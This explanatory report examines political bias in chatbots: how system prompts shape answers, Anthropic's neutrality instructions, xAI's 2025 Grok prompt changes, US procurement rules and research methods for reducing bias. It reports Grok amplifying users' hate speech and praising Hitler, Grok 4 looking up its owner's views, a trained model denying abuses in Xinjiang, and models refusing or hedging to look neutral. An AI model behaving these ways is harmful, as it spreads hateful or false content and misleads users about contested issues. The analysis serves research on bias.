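A company that finds a slant in its chatbot's answers can retrain the model or rewrite the system prompt. Rewriting the prompt is much quicker, because the change takes effect with the next message a user sends. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so a slant stored in them can return when the prompt is missing or when something else in the conversation overrides it.

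### How the instructions act

Software joins the system prompt to the user's message, with markers between them, and the model reads the result as one sequence of tokens. If s is the system prompt and x is the user's message, the model gives an answer y the probability π(y|s, x) instead of π(y|x). Changing s changes the probabilities immediately, but without s the model goes back to π(y|x) and any political lean in those probabilities.

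A base model hasn't been trained to follow system prompts. Given "You are a neutral assistant", it might simply continue with more sentences of the same kind. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow such instructions by having it imitate answers that comply and then rewarding it for complying. Because companies do this training differently, the same sentence can have a strong effect on one company's model and a weak effect on another's.

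Post-training also teaches models to do what users ask, so a developer's neutrality instruction has to overcome the influence of a user's slanted request. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models summarised transcripts, and another model graded the summaries for political neutrality from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.24 to 2.14 when the user's request was slanted, even though the models had a transcript to follow. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did about as badly as one with 8 billion.

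A system prompt has to overcome the model's existing tendencies. Liscio and colleagues found that a small Llama model returned to its original preference after a few turns.

A system prompt doesn't affect the answers developers get when they use the API without it. This may be why Convovo got candidates' names through the API but not from the apps, although apps can also have filters that the API lacks.

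### Anthropic's neutrality instructions

Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Phan and colleagues reprint, describe particular behaviours, not just a general goal of neutrality. If a user asks for an argument for a position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make, attribute it to them, and end with opposing views or factual disputes. It should decline only for very extreme positions, such as support for targeted political violence. It may withhold its own opinions on current political disputes and should treat even inflammatory questions as sincere.

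Anthropic says its system prompts have a substantial, though not foolproof, effect. But its November 2025 post gives no scores for Claude without the prompt, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was.

The omission also affects comparisons between companies, because Anthropic tested some models with their system prompts and others without. GPT-5 ran without one, so it is unclear how much of Claude's lead over it came from Claude's instructions. Anthropic could have compared what users of each app receive by testing every model with its prompt, or learned more about the models themselves by testing them all without one. Gemini had the highest score without any prompt, so a model does not need one to do well on this test.

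System prompts may also partly explain why Opus 4.7 scored five points higher for even-handedness in Anthropic's own test than in Phan and colleagues' run of the public version. Phan and colleagues normally tested Claude through the API, without the neutrality instructions. If Anthropic again included its system prompt, that could account for some of the gap, but the two runs may have differed in other ways.

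### Tests of neutrality instructions

In a more direct comparison, Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 their 1,000 paired requests twice, once through the bare API and once with Anthropic's neutrality instructions in front of every request.

| Measure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
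| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The instructions made Claude treat opposing subjects more similarly, but they made its answers less helpful by almost the same amount. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. The first row supports this conclusion, since the average pair is still slightly asymmetric at 50.8%.

The unchanged average is less informative because the helpfulness judge lowers scores for long caveats, and the instructions require one-sided pieces to end with opposing views. Many answers therefore dropped from fully to partly helpful. A user who wants a campaign speech may well find these answers less helpful too, but a company that wants persuasive essays to include counterarguments would consider the added views an improvement.

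Sentiment Consistency may have improved for a similar reason. Two answers that both end with counterarguments are more alike, even if their main arguments are as uneven as before. The experiment also covers only one model, and Phan and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions to suit any model.

Short appeals to neutrality may do much less. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested them on a non-political bias, the tendency of models to associate their own names with favourable words. The researchers used the system prompt to tell each model, truly or falsely, which model it was. GPT favoured its rival when told that it was the rival, but adding an instruction to be "neutral", or "neutral and unbiased", hardly reduced the preference.

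A possible reason is that "be neutral" does not describe a particular behaviour, whereas Anthropic's text specifies what to write and where. The two experiments do not test this explanation because they used different models and measured different biases. A test would give one model each kind of instruction separately, with the same paired political requests.

### Grok's prompts in 2025

Grok shows how quickly a system prompt can change political answers, and how hard it is to work out afterwards which words caused the change. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it.

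Grok's prompt had also caused trouble before July 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in February users found instructions for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

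The events of July followed in quick succession:

- **4–6 July.** Over the holiday weekend, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. According to Fortune (2025), an update two months earlier had already warned it against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.
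- **7 July.** At about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI changed some of the software that feeds posts to Grok. The change brought back old instructions that the company had meant to retire.
- **8 July.** Grok made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* dates the removal of the "politically incorrect" line to late the same day.
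- **9 July.** xAI released a new model, Grok 4. Its prompt again allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes.
- **11 July.** xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly. Late that night, it apologised and published its explanation of the posts.
- **15 July.** xAI again revised the prompts, this time partly to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions.

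### Which words caused the posts

Many people blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims, and the software developer Simon Willison at first suspected both that line and the one about the media. xAI instead identified three other lines (quoted in Willison, 2025). It found them by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt in turn and testing the results. The first line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

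According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce the leanings of users in the thread, including hate speech. In its statement, reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, xAI said the faulty update was active for 16 hours. It would therefore have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, when, by Czopek's account, Grok began to call its earlier posts an error.

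The timing fits xAI's explanation, but the company has not published its ablation results. Willison also points out that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history, so outsiders who relied on that history were examining the wrong text. xAI soon reused the published "politically incorrect" line, which suggests that the company did not consider it the main cause.

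Both versions of the story involve broad instructions whose effects depend on text the writer never saw. "Politically incorrect" can describe an unpopular but well-supported finding, or a slur. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly but has ugly results in a hateful thread. A company that tests such instructions on ordinary questions may see nothing wrong.

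xAI describes the fault as independent of the underlying language model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, considers it credulous to blame a prompt update at all, since a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into racism. The two positions are partly compatible. The instructions may have set off the posts, while Grok's training determined how far it would go in following them. Musk himself called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". Giving the same three lines and the same threads to other models would help to separate the two causes.

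We also cannot infer what caused the posts from the fact that they stopped. Within about two days, xAI had withdrawn the old instructions, deleted a line from the published prompt, begun to block hate speech and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, and any of these changes could have helped stop the posts.

Grok 4 then showed political behaviour that was not specified in its prompt. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it searched for the views of the company or its owner. xAI responded by instructing the model to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This instruction is much narrower than permission to be politically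 incorrect, and it addresses a behaviour that testers can easily observe. The behaviour could still return if a developer omits the instruction.

Other revisions made the broad permission more specific. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* quotes a version that requires empirical evidence, rather than anecdotes, for politically incorrect claims. When a user asks a subjective political question, that version also lets Grok ignore demands for a particular format or a partisan answer. A model that does this could refuse to pick an option on a forced-choice test and appear more neutral there without any change in its other answers.

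### How the revisions changed Grok's lean

The New York Times measured the political effect of xAI's system prompts by asking Grok 41 survey questions through the API, using prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt.

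By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That is only about 14 of the 41 questions, and some of those changes may be ordinary variation between answers. Even so, the result suggests that a general instruction to distrust the media does not move every answer in the direction its author wants.

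The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. In this case, the system prompt had added a lean that largely disappeared without it.

Brookings instead considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's move to the right. It cites an example from July 2025, when Musk disliked Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day released a version that named low fertility. Such a quick change fits an edited prompt at least as well as new training. Replaying old prompts, as the Times did, is also a better way to isolate their effect. Brookings compared its own quiz results with those of an earlier researcher, and both the weights and the prompt may have changed in between.

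Brookings' quizzes confirm that the shift was uneven. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

### System prompts in US procurement rules

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order lets vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

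The guidance that followed is less demanding about prompts than this might suggest. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, obliges agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- resources for users
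- a way for users to report problems

System prompts fall under "enhanced" transparency, which an agency may request if it thinks its planned use requires more information. This category also covers instructions that a reseller has added to another company's model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

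The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the guidance into a contract clause, which took effect on 8 May. If the government asks, contractors must describe the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, but they may not have to provide the full text. They must check compliance every year unless the government sets another interval. They must also give advance notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, but the clause does not list system prompts among these. xAI changed Grok's prompt several times within two weeks, and an annual check could easily miss such changes. The clause does not yet apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities.

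Hickok (2026) criticises the December guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for only weakly scrutinising existing contracts. Vendors also rarely disclose their system prompts to the public. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, although xAI had promised in 2025 to publish Grok's.

Publishing a system prompt shows what a company has told its model to do, and would have exposed Grok's February and May instructions sooner. It reveals little about a political lean that comes from web text or example answers, because nobody wrote that lean down as an instruction. Detecting such a lean requires testing the finished system. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes assigning users' political identities at random and comparing the answers on a contested topic, a settled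 topic and a topic where nothing is at stake. In its tests, every system followed the user when nothing was at stake, and the systems most restrained on politics followed the user most. Their restraint therefore seems to be a policy for certain topics. A company can change such a policy without notice, and the paper recommends repeating the tests at each release.

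## Methods for reducing the remaining bias, and what they cost

A neutrality instruction works only while it is in the model's context. For a more lasting change, developers have to retrain the model or alter its activations as it generates text. Researchers have tried this at several stages of development. Some methods reduce political bias on a specified measure, while others only push the model toward a different political side.

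### Rebalancing the pretraining text

A developer could equalise the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining set by dropping 44% of the left-leaning ones. This would remove less than 2% of the set and probably do little harm to the model's general abilities. But the classifier that labelled the documents misses many partisan ones, and topics such as gun control and climate could still be heavily imbalanced.

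Ceron and colleagues measured the imbalance in the data but left the effect of changing the data to future work. They also don't recommend equal shares, because giving every opinion the same chance to flourish could violate constitutions or human rights. They prefer that developers document what the data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source. Documentation doesn't reduce a model's lean, though it also doesn't make the model less helpful or accurate.

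Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state news suggests that rebalancing the pretraining data could reduce bias, since adding a few thousand articles changed their model's answers. However, they added those articles after the main pretraining. Testing a fully rebalanced dataset would require pretraining a new model, which is expensive.

### Example answers from both sides

Fine-tuning on example answers is much cheaper. Phan and colleagues cite work by David Rozado in which light supervised fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) studied how the choice of fine-tuning data affects a model's economic and political biases. The same year, Stammbach and colleagues trained a model on comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament so that it could represent many parties' views. If one-sided examples can move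 a model either way, an even mix might leave it in the middle.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried training a model on a mix of opposing political biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6,300 political requests as four imaginary editors, two progressive and two conservative. The progressive editors argued well for progressive requests and poorly for conservative ones, and the conservative editors did the reverse. After fine-tuning on these answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts, compared with 82.0% for the original assistant when instructed to be unbiased.

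The mix fails because fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples. Suppose the model imitates a progressive or a conservative editor at random for each request. Two opposing requests then both get strong answers a quarter of the time and both get weak answers another quarter, so the model treats the two sides equally in half of the pairs. The measured score is close to half, although this could be a coincidence. Such a model favours neither side on average, but each user still gets a slanted answer.

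To reduce the bias, Harris and colleagues labeled each training request with the perspective of the editor who would answer it. At test time they used a label the model had never seen, "UNBIASED", followed by a short description. Even-handedness rose to 64.8%, and refusals fell from 3.8% to 0.5%. When they shuffled the labels, even-handedness stayed at 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not help.

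This could help a developer who cannot avoid slanted data but knows where it came from. Leaving the data out is better when possible, because the original assistant was more even-handed than any fine-tuned version, though it refused more often (8.7%). Harris and colleagues treat their figures as a guide to the direction of the effects rather than their exact size, partly because one Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results.

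Fine-tuning on one political topic can also change a model's stance on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to give right-leaning answers on one topic at a time, such as crime or immigration, and their answers on other topics moved right too. The researchers then found that about 4% of neurons differed strongly in activity between left-trained and right-trained versions on all six topics. Freezing these neurons during fine-tuning reduced the average spillover in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons did not reduce it. The paper reports a 20% reduction, which matches the drop of 0.21 points, but relative to the original spillover the drop is about a third.

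This method can correct one topic without disturbing the rest, and it hardly changed the models' language quality. A company that wants general balance might prefer to keep the spillover, because it could spread balance to topics missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They trained models only toward the left or the right, and their grader had to label every answer as one or the other, with no neutral option.

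Fine-tuning can change political scores even when the developer does not intend it. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) covers fine-tuning for tasks such as classification and summarisation, and reports significant effects on political test scores even from methods that change few parameters. A study that only compares a model before and after political training may therefore attribute a general effect of fine-tuning to the political content. Comparison with a second model, trained the same way on unrelated or shuffled data, helps to separate the two effects.

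### Adversarial alignment

*Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for difficult questions. An "Attacker" model writes provocative questions and statements on sensitive topics, a larger "Actor" model responds, and a "Critic" model discards responses that are evasive, incomplete or inconsistent with the intended values. The three models produced 64,238 training examples. After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the researchers' test rose from 4.21 to 4.86 out of 5 in Chinese and from 3.31 to 4.87 in English.

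But the score measures what the researchers call value consistency, which is agreement with China's mainstream ideology. The method therefore strengthened a national lean. Full agreement earns 5 points and a neutral answer earns 3, so a perfectly neutral model would score lower than the original Qwen. When asked about human rights in Xinjiang, GPT-4o described possible serious violations, while the model that Gao and colleagues trained denied that there was any oppression.

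The experiment does show how effective targeted examples can be. The researchers built their own model on a Chinese version of Llama 3, further pretrained it on 33.7 GB of mainly official text, and then gave it ordinary fine-tuning. It then scored 3.72 in Chinese but only 2.06 in English. Adversarial examples in both languages raised these scores to 4.80 and 4.59.

The training also reduced accuracy. When asked about the 1969 border conflict over Zhenbao Island, the trained model kept to the desired stance but got the time and place wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may be partly responsible.

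A developer could use the same procedure to make a model more balanced, with an Attacker that looks for questions that bring out a slant and a Critic that rejects uneven answers. The published results make it plausible that this would shift the model's answers, but they don't give reason to expect that the model would become neutral.

### Preference data and reward models

Ordinary preference data contain little political contrast, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Bhatia and colleagues did this, and their models shifted a long way, but toward one side. Weeber and colleagues trained models on agreement and disagreement with manifesto statements, and most of the models' written summaries still leaned left. Training for neutrality would require preference data in which balanced answers are the preferred ones, in many formats.

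Developers can also add an adjustable political term to the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one that equals the score for conservative argument in an answer minus the score for liberal argument. Developers use the reward to select among candidate answers, then train the model on the selected ones. If the political term has infinite weight, the selected answer is simply the most conservative or the most liberal candidate.

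A moderate weight could offset an existing lean, as extra reward for right-leaning answers would in the worked example about immigration. But the developer would need to know the size of the lean on each topic. Fulay and colleagues' reward models favoured the left on immigration and the right on taxation, so applying the same correction to both would worsen the lean on one of them.

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits the reward model. Across five reward models, the better of its two versions improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Two small assistants trained with an edited reward model became less wordy and less sycophantic, without a loss in answer quality. The method could help reduce political slant that comes from agreeing with the user, but the results are little evidence that it would reduce a fixed lean toward one party.

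### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues reward balance directly with a reinforcement learning method called Political Consistency Training. They started from Wikipedia's list of roughly a thousand controversial issues and used an AI classifier to select about 500 with a clear left–right dimension in US or Western politics. They turned these into two sets of 500 prompts.

The first set trains helpfulness. Its prompts have the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a position, policy, movement or person on the left or the right. A helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. Refusals and both-sides evasions receive a negative reward. The top score requires a direct answer with specific evidence, a measured tone and some awareness of the counterarguments.

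The second set trains balance with open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two "anchor" answers on each topic, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A sentiment judge then places the model's answer on a scale from 1, as left-wing as the left anchor, to 5, as right-wing as the right anchor. It also scores the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward multiplies the points for balance by the points for substance:

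| Answer to an open request | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with a vague conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but short and generic | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The reward multiplies the two numbers, so the short, generic answer gets zero. If the reward added them instead, that answer would get 4 points for its balance, the same total as the strongly slanted but substantive answer.

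A model trained only for balance could score well by hedging everything, and one trained only for helpfulness could score well by enthusiastically agreeing with every request. Phan and colleagues give no figures for training on one goal alone, but existing models come close to both failures. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, the measure of even treatment, and 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% and 82.9% on the same measures.

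Despite the method's name, the judges score one answer at a time, and no reward depends on comparing the answers to two opposing requests. Only the later tests make that comparison, so equal treatment has to come from holding every answer to the same standard.

The reward is also higher for a somewhat slanted answer with a clear verdict than for a balanced answer that leaves the verdict open. Some companies would reject that ranking. Anthropic, for example, might prefer the balanced answer because it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions.

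### Results and limits of the training

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and had a different model, GPT-5.5, judge the main results.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's pairs | 4% | 0% |
| Forced policy choices (Democrats near −10, Republicans near +10) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

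This small model outperformed every commercial model in the study on both consistency measures. But its score of 61.5% still corresponds to an average asymmetry of 0.77 on the judge's scale, where 1 means slight bias, so much of the covert bias remains.

The improvement appears under all four judges, though its size varies. Under the three other judges, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, compared with 17.4% to 23.1% for the original model. All four judges used the same list of 38 rhetorical techniques that guided the training. The training and test subjects may also overlap, since both include well-known American controversies, and the wording "Tell me how good X is" appears in both. Sentiment Consistency still rose by more than 30 points in all five test formats.

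The trained model also did very well on Anthropic's test, which is more independent evidence because its prompts and grading instructions differ from those used in training. The questions about trade-offs between lives resemble the training even less. Before training, the value Qwen placed on people with a given political orientation typically differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5.

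The model's overt lean, measured by forced policy choices, shrank by more than a third even though the training did not target it. The model was still much closer to prominent Democrats than to prominent Republicans. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate and recommend policies. They do not regard the midpoint as the ideal because the middle position on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

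The method may reduce factual accuracy, though by how much is unknown. The helpfulness judge gives a positive reward only to answers with specific evidence, such as dates, statistics or quotations, but it is not instructed to check whether the evidence is true, so a small model could earn the reward with invented figures. Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy that would reveal this. They also measured helpfulness only on political prompts, so the effect on other tasks is unclear.

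The researchers acknowledge that the training covers only single questions. A model could pass all these tests and still become less helpful to a user who mentions a political opinion during a long conversation about something else.

### Who decides which topics are counterparts

Phan and colleagues chose the 50 test pairs by hand. Some are close matches, such as the senators Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz. Others are harder to defend. The list pairs systemic racism, a claim about how a society works, with rugged individualism, an ideal of character. It also pairs empathy with logic, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. A person who doesn't associate logic with the right would see no political bias in a model that praises logic more warmly than empathy.

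These pairs affect the scores but not the training, where AI models make the equivalent decisions. The classifier decides which topics have two sides and summarises each side's position. The training then treats the midpoint between Gemini's left-wing and right-wing anchors as balanced. If the left-wing anchor on a topic were strongly partisan and the right-wing one mild, the midpoint would be left of centre, and the training would reward a left-leaning answer as balanced.

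To choose a model to write the anchors, Phan and colleagues had an AI judge audit four candidates. The judge found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs usable but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, mostly because GPT-5.5's two versions were too similar. GPT-5.5 also refused or reversed the right-wing spin in 1.9% of cases, but never the left-wing spin. The audit could detect anchors that were too alike or leaned the wrong way, but it did not measure whether the two were equally far from the centre, which the midpoint depends on.

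Phan and colleagues propose testing anchors that people write and label. Conservatives and progressives could each write their own side's anchor, or at least confirm that it represents them. This would resemble the standard Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, under which a model should describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

A left-to-right scale also fits some countries poorly. Sweden, for example, has eight parliamentary parties, and the scale cannot show whether an answer treats all of them fairly. Phan and colleagues still expect the method to work in multi-party systems with local topics.

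### Character training

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used character training to reward Claude for a set of written traits, some of which concern political even-handedness. According to these, nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers, and it should respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. It should also avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views and anything usable as political advertising.

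Outsiders can read and criticise written traits, but the traits can conflict with one another or with other goals. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, but a persuasive essay is meant to change minds. A model that applied the trait about rhetoric too strictly would refuse to write such essays or would weaken them. If it did this for both sides, it would stay even-handed but be less useful.

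No public result isolates the effect of this training. Anthropic's published scores combine the effects of the system prompt, the traits and every other stage of training. Claude Opus 4.7 also did well in Phan and colleagues' run without the system prompt, but that does not show which part of its training is responsible.

Anthropic could isolate the effect of the political traits by taking a version of Claude from just before character training, training one copy with the traits and one without, and testing both with no system prompt. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we can't tell how much of Claude's even-handedness comes from the traits.

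### Steering and unlearning

Activation steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried it on two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They turned statements from the Political Compass quiz into opposing pairs in English, Urdu and Punjabi, and found directions in five layers that separated the two sides. They then added a weighted combination of these directions to the activations while the models wrote. Measured bias on social issues fell by about 50%, and by up to 60%. On economic issues it fell by less than 5%, though a direction from a single layer reduced it by about 30% at best.

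Their main measure is a crude count of words from two lists, with "equality", "rights" and "justice" as progressive and "heritage", "moral" and "stability" as conservative. It divides the difference between the two counts by their total. An essay that defends gun rights therefore scores as progressive. An answer with none of the listed words scores zero, or perfectly neutral, so steering that only makes a model vaguer would appear to remove its bias. The researchers also used a stance classifier for Urdu, which showed both models moving toward the centre. Answer quality declined on some economic prompts in Punjabi.

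Adding the same vector to every answer also shifts answers that were already balanced. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the vector's strength from word to word, making it strongest when the model is confident about the next word and weakest when many words are about equally likely. It also aligns the directions found in other languages with the English ones, so that one correction can work for all of them. The paper reports less bias on both axes of the Political Compass with little loss of quality, and a clearer effect in DeepSeek than in Mistral.

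However, confidence about the next word is a poor sign of bias, because a model is also confident when it states a well-known date or quotes a law. This method could therefore change the model's most reliable statements the most. Using English as the reference also assumes that neutral English text is a suitable standard for political debate in other languages.

Tam found that deleting the partisan direction from Llama 3.1 8B still left some answers politically slanted, and regards the method as weakening partisan content without guaranteeing neutrality. Tam's examples also suggest that the deletion may make the model less accurate. With the direction deleted, the model's text about packing the Supreme Court had an invented byline naming a real commentator. However, the published examples do not include the unaltered model's answers, so the model may invent sources even without the deletion.

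Unlearning would go further by training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. For political bias, it is hard to choose what to remove. A useful assistant has to know how partisans argue, and its tendency to favour one side is harder to separate from the rest of the model than a list of facts would be.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the researchers measured | Model | Change | Outside the training context |
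|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples from both sides (Harris and colleagues) | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% without labels, 64.8% with them | Held on new prompts of the same task types |
| Freezing shared political neurons (Zhang and colleagues) | Spillover to other topics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 to 0.42 | Similar in three other models, but no test of neutrality |
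| Adversarial alignment (Gao and colleagues) | Agreement with China's mainstream ideology, out of 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 to 4.86 in Chinese, 3.31 to 4.87 in English | Not shown, because training covered both languages and the tested domains |
| Political Consistency Training (Phan and colleagues) | Sentiment and Helpfulness Consistency | Qwen3-14B | 20.9% to 61.5%, and 51.6% to 95.1% | Partly: even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, but a smaller overt lean remained |
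| Character training (Anthropic) | Even-handedness of finished models | Claude | No comparison with and without it | Unknown |
| Steering with combined directions (Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) | Partisan keywords | Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B | About 50% less on social issues, under 5% less on economic ones | Not shown beyond Political Compass topics |

The figures are not comparable across methods because each row uses a different measure. Political Consistency Training has the strongest evidence, since it moved one model toward balance on several tests that differ from its training. All the measured changes come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently, and their developers would have to preserve many more abilities.

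### When the evidence favours one side

All these methods need a target, and equal treatment is the wrong target when the evidence clearly favours one side. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Under this rule, a model should not balance a well-established finding with a denial of it, but it should still present competing views on how to respond to the finding.

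Phan and colleagues say that their training does not change consensus positions. One safeguard is their instruction to Gemini to make no incorrect claims in either anchor. But two accurate texts can still create very different impressions. On climate change, a right-wing anchor might emphasize the uncertainty of forecasts, and a left-wing one the damage that scientists expect. If the scientific evidence as a whole is closer to one anchor, rewarding the midpoint draws the model away from the evidence.

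The tests can also give a model a low score for reflecting real differences in evidence. After training, Qwen's Sentiment Consistency was lowest, at 52.2%, on requests for evidence that something is good or bad. This may be because the evidence about two subjects often does differ. To make a pair of answers fully symmetrical, the model would then have to pad the weaker case or leave out part of the stronger one.

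The more a model's political lean comes from facts, the more often reducing it conflicts with truthfulness. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models for truthfulness and found that they leaned left. Facts alone do not seem to explain that lean, so developers could probably correct much of it on questions of value without rewarding false statements.

Political Consistency Training could protect accuracy by multiplying in a third score, which would be zero for any answer with a false claim, however balanced and substantive the answer is. This would also discourage invented statistics. The grader would have to judge contested facts reliably, and partisans disagree about some of those too. But checking a single claim against its sources is easier than agreeing on whether the tone of a whole answer is fair.
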